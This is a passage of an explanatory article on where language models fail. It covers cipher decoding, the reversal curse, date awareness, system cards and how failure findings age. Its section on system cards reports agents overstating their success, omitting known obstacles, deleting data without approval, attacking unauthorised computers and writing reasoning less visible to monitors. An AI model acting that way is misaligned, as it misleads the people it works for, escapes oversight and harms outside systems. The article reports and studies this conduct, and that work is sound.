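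## Failure on tasks, dates and languages that are thin in the training data

In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 a sentence in a simple code and told it to move every letter 12 places back in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly when they encoded it with a shift of 13, which is far more common on the internet.

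GPT-4's answer was wrong, and its fluent English gave the user no reason to doubt it. The phrase "blindness outside training domains" conflates these two faults. If a model's stated confidence falls along with its accuracy on rare tasks, users still know which answers to check, so the model is blind only if its confidence stays high. The evidence that accuracy falls on unfamiliar material is much stronger than the evidence that confidence doesn't fall with it, because many experiments record only whether the answers are right.

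### How a likelier sentence wins

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places in the alphabet. People often use the 13-place version, rot-13, in online forums to hide puzzle hints from readers who don't want them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used shift ciphers to study how training on internet text affects tasks that seem unrelated to predicting that text. They predicted that how ordinary the decoded message sounds would affect how well a language model decodes it, even though decoding has only one right answer.

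Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The probability of an answer, given the coded text, is proportional to how well the code fits that answer, multiplied by the answer's prior probability as text. A program that applied the cipher perfectly would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the prior would make no difference. A model that applies the cipher only roughly gives several answers a fit above zero, so those that are more probable as text have an advantage.

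GPT-4 decoded a message as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users" when the correct text was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." An example with invented numbers, using only the name, shows how this can happen. If the coded letters favour Annathon over Annabeth by 100 to 1, but training has made Annabeth 1,000 times more likely beforehand, then Annabeth is favoured overall by 10 to 1, and the model gives the right name only about 9% of the time. McCoy and colleagues claim that a model's training problem has this form and that its errors should therefore follow the same pattern, but not that the model works out the two factors separately.

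The researchers tested this with three sets of sentences: 100 from a news service, the same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and that second set with its words shuffled. Each set was less probable than the one before. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of about the same difficulty, such as standard Pig Latin (a children's word game) and an obscure variant.

| Task for GPT-4 | Probable or common version | Improbable or rare version |
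|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

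GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that were each a single token, so its trouble with ciphers probably didn't arise because tokens hide the spelling of words. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for a direct answer, so the model usually had to shift all the letters without writing out any working. They claimed only that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for models, and said that models might well manage them with better prompts.

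These results are for a 2023 model. In an informal test in April 2026, the programming site Invent with Python (2026) sent chatbots a short rot-13 message asking them to address the writer as Christopher, and models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did so. Rot-13 is a common cipher and the message was an ordinary sentence, so the test shows little about rare shifts or strange messages.

### What reasoning changed

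A reasoning model can decode a cipher one letter at a time, which should improve the fit. If written steps raised the evidence for Annathon from 100:1 to 100,000:1, the right name would be favored by 100:1 despite the prior. On this account, reasoning should shrink the effect of probability, but some of that effect should remain wherever the steps are unreliable.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, behaved much like this. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version on many of the same tasks. On shift ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Rare variants of tasks, however, had become much easier. It got 99.9% right when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% when using the first.

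Differences can be hard to see when scores are near 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", and it sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. On ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 places when the answer was a very probable sentence, but did worse with the 12-place shift when the answer was less probable. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a case study of shift ciphers, varied difficulty, frequency and answer probability independently. McCoy and colleagues cite it as evidence that probability affects models even when they write out their steps.

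The amount of hidden reasoning o1 wrote varied with the difficulty of the task. The model tended to write more when the answer was improbable, and on acronyms it used far more tokens for the rare variant, although it got nearly all of them right. This was a poor warning for users, who could see the number of tokens but not the reasoning itself. McCoy and colleagues compared groups of questions, so their figures don't show whether long reasoning predicts that a particular answer is wrong.

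### Facts learned in one direction

Training data can contain a fact but not in the form a question needs. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people and works, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order.

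When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model supplied the correct name 96.7% of the time if the question gave the description, but the correct description only 0.1% of the time if the question gave the name. When training put the name first, a question that gave the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Training had left no detectable trace of the fact in that direction, so better sampling wouldn't have recovered it.

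The failure is milder with real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 79% of the questions correctly. When given the names of the parents it had identified, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts was right. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Some of the gap may come from post-training that discourages models from identifying private people, but base versions of Llama, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

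More training text doesn't automatically fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up constantly and most come up very rarely. Even trillions of tokens may therefore include a rare fact in only one order. Training models on text in both directions, with names kept intact, greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%, so next-token prediction is part of the cause.

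A model can usually reverse "A is B" when the statement is in its context window, but it doesn't do this with facts it learned in training. For example, a model that can't recall Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can usually name him if the user pastes in a sentence saying that she is Tom Cruise's mother.

### A model that knew only two operations

Reasoning steps can be combined in far more ways than a fact can be usefully ordered, so no training set covers every combination. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested how models handle combinations that were not in their training data. Developers of commercial models don't disclose their training data, so the researchers trained their own models on strings of letters, which let them control exactly what the data contained.

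The models learned two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string as a reasoning step. They got every step and answer right on combinations from training. They got the whole chain exactly right 0.01% of the time on new combinations of operations they had seen, and 0% of the time when the test included an operation they had never seen.

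Looking at the steps and the answers separately gives a stranger result:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate twice; rotate then shift; shift then rotate | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate then shift | Shift then rotate | 0% | 100% |

The second result is possible because the two operations give the same outcome in either order. APPLE, for example, always becomes CCYRN. The model seems to have followed the order it knew, so it reached the right answer through the wrong steps. When it had to shift twice, its steps were right but its final answer was almost always wrong. Anyone who used the reasoning to judge the answer would have been misled in both cases. This is more direct evidence than the drop in accuracy that the output doesn't warn readers of errors, although Zhao and colleagues didn't ask the models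 how confident they were.

The scoring exaggerates the collapse, because one wrong letter anywhere fails the whole chain. The average edit distance, a measure of how much the text has to change to become correct, was 0.13 on new combinations and 0.30 on entirely new operations, where 0 means a perfect match. The models learned the unfamiliar kind of example after further training in which only about 0.015% of the examples were of that kind. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and they tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

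Zhao and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × D + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss on one question, n is the number of training examples, and D measures how far the test questions differ from the training data, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives only an upper limit on the model's loss, so a large D doesn't imply that the model must do badly. If losses run from 0 to 1 and D is 0.5, the limit is already at least 1, the worst possible loss, so any loss is consistent with the theorem. The evidence that reasoning is a mirage therefore has to come from the experiments.

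Sean Goedecke, a blogger critical of the paper, points out that it relies on a model of about 600,000 parameters. Commercial models are many thousands of times larger, and a model that small might fail for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. In the current version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (14 billion). They report similar trends throughout.

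That largely answers the objection about size, but the range of training material also matters. A model of 3 billion parameters trained only on letter strings has had little chance to learn what "do the same thing again" means in general. Llama 3 and Qwen3 had already been trained on text about many procedures before the fine-tuning, so their results count for more. But they still learned the two operations from a narrow set of examples, which isn't how people usually give a chatbot a new task.

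### Rules for languages that do not exist

People usually describe a new task in words. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, without giving examples of correct output. Their paper, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, argues against the strong form of the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which can recombine surface patterns of words but can't form abstractions.

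In one test, GPT-4o received a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, described as the building blocks of a new language, and was told to write a story in that language. In its typical story, 57% of letter pairs came from the list. When the prompt contained the same list but the task was to write an ordinary English story, the share was 0.2%. A model that simply repeated whatever appeared in its prompt would have used the rare pairs both times.

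In the hardest tasks, the models had to translate between two invented systems while following 15 or more rules at once. An ending that marked the past in one system marked the future in the other. One task used mainly digits and punctuation, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Median similarity to that answer, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Qwen3 sometimes got it exactly right. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the correct answers.

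They claim only that some abstraction exists, and a few exact translations are enough to show that. The results also support McCoy and colleagues, because performance fell steeply as the symbols became less familiar. Word patterns still influenced the output even when the model was following a rule that went against them.

The models received the new rule in different ways, which can explain why Zhao's letter strings and these languages seem to give contradictory evidence. Zhao's models had to extend a pattern from their training examples and nearly always failed, while some of Zimmerman's could apply a rule spelled out in the prompt. Similarly, in the reversal curse, models can reverse a fact in the context window but not one from training. This is a good reason to write out the rules of an unusual task in full instead of naming the task and hoping the model knows it.

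Real languages differ greatly in how much text is available for training. English is called high-resource, while a language with many speakers but little digital text is low-resource. A model is trained on fewer examples of a low-resource language and fewer facts stated in it, so it often has to carry over something it learned in English, and it can't be assumed to do this reliably. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues that used a different method and found the same effect of order in translation, so practice in translating from English may do little for translation into English.

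Song and colleagues review studies in which models gave contradictory moral judgements, or reasoned better or worse about moral questions, depending on the language of the question. Someone who reads only one of the languages cannot notice this. To measure the gap in accuracy between languages fairly, testers need to ask the same questions in each language, carefully translated. To find out whether a model's stated confidence reflects this gap, they would also have to compare that confidence across languages. Zhao and colleagues did not test transfer between languages.

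### Games without instructions

A written rule makes an unfamiliar task easier, so a stricter test withholds it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI agent into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent has to try actions and infer the rules from what changes. People can solve all the games. The scores below come from the foundation's own tests on unpublished games.

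| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes on the model's chosen action and records what has happened. ARC Prize uses its standard harness for models from every company and uses the resulting scores to compare them. The other harness lets features designed by the model's own company, in this case OpenAI, manage the context window. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores date from its launch, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from later progress in the model.

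If a model loses a game under one harness and wins it under the other, it was able to work out the rules. It probably lost because useful information had dropped out of its context window or become hard to find there. Some failures that look like an inability to handle novelty therefore come from the same difficulty with long records that affects conversations and long tasks.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months shows that language models' near-total failure on these games was not permanent. Memorised solutions probably explain little of the rise, because the games are unpublished. But this type of game became more familiar over those months, since developers could study the published examples and train models on similar games. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that even a little relevant training material can improve performance substantially. The scores can't distinguish a general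 improvement in learning new rules from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. Testing models on a new format the day it is released would be a fairer test of novelty. When this format was released in March, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

Games also give the player feedback. An agent that misunderstands a rule sees its move fail and can try another, so it doesn't need to know in advance what it doesn't know. A user who asks for a translation into a language they can't read can't point out the model's mistakes. A model could therefore score well on ARC-AGI-3 and still be poor at warning users about possible errors on tasks where it gets only one attempt.

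### What year a model takes it to be

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. It has no clock, so unless software puts the date in its context window, it can only guess the current date from what it learned in training. The training data is a poor guide to the cutoff because people keep writing about each year well after it ends, so the last months before a cutoff are always underrepresented.

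van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked at OLMo 2, an open model whose data runs to December 2023. They counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in its pretraining text. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. An earlier method, which estimates the cutoff from how well a model predicts text of different dates, put the cutoff of the 7-billion-parameter version at September 2018, more than five years too early.

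Verb tense was a better clue to a model's training cutoff. A model will continue "In 1960 there" with "was", but for a year well in the future it will use "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated the cutoff as the first year for which present and future verbs became more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, this estimate was off by about 10 months on average. So a model can have quite precise information about when its data ends without being able to state it. When asked directly for the current year in ten different ways, base versions of OLMo 2 gave averages between 2011 and 2016.

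Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example answers, changed this. Both sizes of OLMo 2 then answered 2023 to every version of the question. They also became more confident, with the probability they gave to their chosen year rising from around 5% to between 50% and 60%. The answer was correct relative to the training data but wrong for anyone who used the models in a later year.

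Developers can put today's date in the system prompt. In the experiments, this changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but it changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on data with altered years made verb tense match the target year in one of eight models. A chatbot could therefore correctly say that it is 2026 and still tend to write about 2025 in the future tense. The experiments covered next-word predictions after short phrases, in open models that are small by commercial standards, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversation.

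Models also have difficulty with events after their training cutoff. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked older models about outcomes such as the US president's approval rating on a given day. Accuracy declined for dates after a model's release, and it declined faster in newer and stronger models. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because a question about a date before the release may only require recall, while one about a later date requires a forecast. A model that recalls more of the earlier outcomes therefore has more accuracy to lose.

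Zhu and colleagues also measured how well models predicted new text. BBC news became harder to predict over time, but Wikipedia pages hardly did. In a sample of the material, GPT-4o classed about 98% of the Wikipedia text as historical and about 92% of the BBC text as concerning recent events. A new page about the history of India contains little that is missing from a model's training data, so a document's date is only a rough guide to whether its contents are out of distribution.

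## How developers and researchers record failures

Developers and researchers both publish findings about where models are likely to fail, but their findings overlap only partly. Developers test heavily for harmful behaviour and for improvement on their previous model, while researchers tend to look for tasks that models can't do.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every trained model come with a short document describing its intended uses, test results and limits. They wanted developers to break the results down by condition. For example, their card for a program that detects smiles in photographs gives separate error rates for men and women and for younger and older people. This kind of breakdown is close to a list of failure modes because it shows the conditions under which errors are frequent.

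Unlike a smile detector, which has one task, a chatbot has too many for anyone to complete such a table. Chatbot developers now publish system cards, which are much longer and give a lot of space to safety. The "system" is what users get, which includes filters, a system prompt and tools as well as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages. Judging by its table of contents, about one page covers hallucination and 28 cover whether people can detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model.

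### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI tested Astra for hallucination on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It counted how often Astra's reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the text gives no rate. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

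Choosing questions in this way can favour the newer model. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, but not the same 10. If testers keep only the questions the first model got wrong, it will fail all 10 while the second might fail one. The second would then look ten times better even though the models are equally good. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It expected its older models to do worse because the prompts had been written to defeat them. The size of the effect on the hallucination test depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says only that they came from "our prior models".

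Anthropic has published results that separate wrong answers from refusals. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes the model's results on ECLeKTic, a test of whether a model can use a fact recorded in one language to answer a question in another. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly, the lowest share among the models compared, and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If the rest were correct, it got about 33% right, and 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The guide describes the model as well calibrated, but these figures don't show that.

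In a test of questions based on false premises, the same model rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these results can't be compared with those in its earlier cards. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its safety scores. Readers therefore can't compare successive cards to see whether a failure is becoming rarer, and have to rely on the comparisons within each card. Some of those comparisons have no numbers. In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy only as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

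In their cards, both companies treat long conversations as a safety problem. OpenAI simulated extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and measured the share of Astra's replies that complied with its policies. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests over several turns as similar to that of Opus 4.8. These tests do not measure whether a model forgets an instruction given ten messages earlier.

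OpenAI's tests on unfamiliar material have a similar limitation. Some put Astra in situations outside its training distribution, including several OpenAI devised after training ended. These tests measure whether the model obeys restrictions, not whether its answers become less accurate. The card has firmer figures for medicine, a specialised field. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters an answer runs beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Clinicians can see from these scores that the model has improved, but not which kinds of question it still gets wrong.

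The part of the card most relevant to long tasks is a simulation based on 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the results of their commands. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour by severity.

| Share of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
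|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or higher, such as deleting cloud data without approval | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Severity 1 or 2, such as claiming more success than the work justifies | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI emphasises the first row, which amounts to 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. The second row matters more to most users, because the monitor flagged about one in seven of Astra's final turns for a lesser fault. That category covers several kinds of misbehaviour, so not all of these flags were for false claims of success. Each model took over only for the last turn, so the simulation can't show how errors build up over a conversation.

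OpenAI also tested whether its models report honestly on their own work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done in coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. These ratios don't show how often users will encounter the problem, because a tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%. OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions it normally includes in its products to discourage such behaviour, so users of those products may encounter it less often.

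System cards can also record ways in which a new model is worse than an earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a page headed "Blocker Deception". According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A user who knows this has good reason to ask an agent what it was unable to do, and to check the result.

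Other statements in the cards are too general to test. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through training to "recognize their mistakes", but it doesn't say how many they recognise, which would help someone decide whether to check a model's work.

Developers sometimes publish a comparison with a competitor. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that its legal product made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of 120 legal assignments. The product combines GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and special instructions. A reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model without knowing what tools Opus 5.5 had. Like the ratios in OpenAI's card, the percentage doesn't show how many errors remain.

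### What outsiders can see

The European Union requires companies to disclose some information that their cards often omit, though not necessarily to the public. Under its AI Act, companies must give businesses that build on their general-purpose models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation, which covers the model's architecture and size, intended and prohibited uses, training data, and the computing power and energy that went into it. The form has no separate heading for known failures or error rates, so much of what a company discloses about limitations may have to appear in its description of suitable uses.

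The form specifies whether each answer is for businesses that build on the model, the EU's AI Office or national authorities. The businesses get their part from the model's developer, while the authorities have to request theirs and keep it confidential. The code encourages developers to consider making the information public but doesn't require it. An ordinary chatbot user therefore has no right to see the completed form.

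The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, scored companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to new criteria and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The missing information about use matters most for recording failures, because outsiders can see test results but have little idea how often people encounter the same errors.

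In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing the model's architecture, training data or training method. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the growing scarcity of information to competition. Developers have good practical reasons to keep test questions private too. OpenAI's hallucination test consists of users' conversations, publishing a jailbreak that still works would help attackers, and test questions become less useful once other developers can train on them. But these reasons don't explain why a company would withhold an error rate. Competition might, because a company can use a competitor's errors in its marketing, as OpenAI's legal comparison shows.

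Researchers can test a commercial model without the developer's help, but they may not know exactly what they are testing. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply may depend on a hidden system prompt, a filter, a web search or several models working together. If the chatbot gives a wrong date, the model may have lacked the fact, or the search may have returned a bad page. Developers also usually don't disclose exactly how the system chooses each token from the probabilities. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using an open model, whose weights they can download and run without the other components, but open models often have fewer users.

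This lack of information matters more for some claims than for others. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient for an existence proof, which only has to show that something can happen. One transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can invent a court case. Showing that one company's model invents cases more often than another's requires knowing the version of each and having some way to separate the model from the software around it. Such a comparison can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by 10 November it had introduced Fable 5.2, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

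### One failure in two classifications

Researchers have described so many failures that several have tried to classify them. Song and colleagues classify each reasoning failure in two ways. The first is by the kind of reasoning the task needs. Embodied reasoning depends on interaction with the physical world. Informal reasoning relies on intuitive judgement, as in working out what another person believes. Formal reasoning applies explicit rules to symbols, as in mathematics and code.

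Song and colleagues then classify failures by how they arise. A fundamental failure comes from the way models are built and trained, and affects many tasks. An application-specific limitation is confined to a particular field, and a robustness issue appears when minor changes to a task produce a different result. A failure can have more than one of these labels. For example, they treat the tendency of early information to distort later judgements as a fundamental failure that also makes models less robust.

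Vinay classifies failures by where they occur in a working software system, with five in each of three groups:

| Reasoning | Input and context | System and operation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Ambiguous or incomplete prompts | Invalid calls to tools |
| Self-contradiction | Malicious instructions hidden in text | Breakdown of an outside tool |
| Planning collapse and looping | Loss of earlier context | Lost communication between agents |
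| Overconfidence | Unfamiliar domains | Violation of business rules |
| Disregard of the task's constraints | Conflicting instructions | Lower accuracy caused by cost-cutting |

Vinay's abstract names "multi-step reasoning drift" as one of the fifteen failure modes, but the list itself has no separate entry for it. The closest entries are self-contradiction and planning collapse. Someone counting papers on reasoning drift could therefore include or exclude this one, depending on whether they read past the abstract.

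GPT-4's failure to decode a message with each letter shifted by 12 places fits either classification. In Song and colleagues' terms, decoding is formal reasoning. The failure is fundamental if McCoy and colleagues are right that it comes from training models to predict text. It is also a robustness issue, because GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13. These labels cover the likely cause and the odd dependence on the size of the shift, but not the fact that GPT-4 answered with a fluent sentence about the apocalypse, which gave the user no warning that the answer was wrong.

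In Vinay's list, the same failure belongs under overconfidence and, more loosely, under hallucination and unfamiliar domains. These labels convey the risk to a user. Vinay notes that fabricated information can pass from one part of a system to the next without any error signal, so a program that received GPT-4's sentence would proceed as if it were correct. But the labels don't show that a shift of 13 would work or that ordinary sentences are easier to decode than strange ones, so an engineer could learn from the list that the output needs checking, but not which inputs to check first.

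Some failures fit one classification much better than the other. For example, a search tool may break down and the model may answer without mentioning it. Vinay's classification has an entry for the broken tool, while Song and colleagues focus on reasoning. Neither has a separate category for the model's silence, which OpenAI measures as a form of deception.

A classification also can't show how common each failure is, because rare and common failures each get one entry. Hallucination and lost communication between agents have equal places in Vinay's list, although someone who only uses a chatbot will never encounter the second.

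### How failures get into the record

Whether a failure appears can depend on the test. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack computers outside their assigned task. The test gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed an easier, unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did.

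The card also describes a different test of Astra, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The problems were again difficult, but this time internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on real systems could differ. Even so, if the card had included only OpenAI's own test, it would have reported no such attacks by Astra.

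Developers also drop tests that have become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its tests for malicious instructions hidden in text because recent models had nearly perfect scores. This saves effort and makes room for harder tests, but later cards no longer show whether the old problem has stayed fixed.

Researchers are selective for a different reason. A surprising failure is more interesting to publish than another success. Song and colleagues describe a typical project as starting with a simple test that exposes a glaring failure, followed by larger studies to find out how general it is. This is a sensible way to discover failures but a poor way to estimate how often a model fails overall. If researchers tried 100 simple puzzles and wrote papers only about the five a model couldn't solve, every paper would describe a failure even though the model had solved the other 95. The larger studies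 partly correct for this, but they usually measure the failure somebody has already found.

Incident databases collect failures from actual use, but only if someone notices and reports them. The public AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on submitted reports, many of which are news articles. Charlotin's database of court decisions has a stricter standard for including a case, but it also misses failures that no one notices or reports.

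A database can overrepresent the errors that are easiest to notice. Suppose lawyers file 100 documents that cite invented cases and another 100 that misrepresent real ones. If courts notice 80 of the first kind and 10 of the second, models will seem, in the database, to invent cases eight times as often as they misrepresent them. The failures that Vinay describes as silent are even less likely to appear, because the user may never learn of them.

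Automated monitoring can find errors that nobody reported. Unlike incident databases, it also records the total number of tasks, such as the 54,218 in OpenAI's simulation, so researchers can calculate how often errors occur. But its results depend on how much evidence is available to the monitor. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by examining the models' written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flagged misbehaviour could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI now applies similar monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which gives it a far larger record of failures in use than any public database.

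## How long a recorded failure remains true

A published failure applies to the particular models tested, and developers often replace those models before most readers hear of it. In September 2026, Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* described an experiment in which University of Arizona researchers repeated 100 false statements to seven chatbots, up to 50 times each. GPT-3.5 agreed with the false statements in 12.3% of interactions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. The newest of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the results don't show how the newer chatbots in use when the article appeared would respond.

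In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly findings about language models go out of date. They retested 50 widely cited claims on newer models.

### Fifty claims and twenty models

The claims come from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. Eight developers released the 20 models between July 2024 and September 2026. The panel includes small and large models, and both open and closed ones. For each claim, Queen and Zou ran the same test on all 20 models, fitted a trend line to the results by release date, and took the line's value at the end of September 2026.

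They express that value as a relative effect size, e, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. For a simple error rate, e is the new rate divided by the old one. A claim expires when e is 0.2 or less. Suppose a paper reported that models gave up 40% of their correct answers when a user objected. If the trend line is now at 12%, e is 0.3 and the claim has weakened. At 8%, e is 0.2 and the claim has expired, although models still give up about one correct answer in twelve.

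The measure is relative, so it doesn't reflect how serious the remaining failure is. A failure that falls from 90% to 18% counts as expired, while one that falls from 2% to 1% counts only as weakened.

| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references, giving up correct answers when challenged |
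| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, losing track of instructions over several turns, hallucination in niche domains, invented software packages, jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Most of the expired claims concern things that models couldn't do. Developers can train against many such failures directly, because a computer can check a letter count or a sum, but there is no answer key for how much praise an essay deserves. This would explain why preferences have lasted longer, though seven of the ten claims about models as judges and raters also expired or weakened. One of the expired claims was that models prefer abstracts written by AI, and the trend line now shows the opposite preference.

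Models have come to prefer their own text more strongly, which is a problem for researchers, who often use one model to grade another. If the grader belongs to the same family as one of the models it grades, that model may get a better score than it deserves. The random numbers models give are also becoming less evenly distributed, but this is less of a problem because a user can get a random number from an ordinary program.

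A failure judged expired on the original paper's test can still appear on a harder one. Queen and Zou list giving up correct answers under challenge as expired, but GPT-5.6 Terra still gave up most of its correct positions on factual questions when Tang and colleagues argued with it for 25 turns. In the Arizona experiment, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with false statements 1% of the time when the researchers only repeated them and 22.2% of the time when they argued.

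### The average life of a claim

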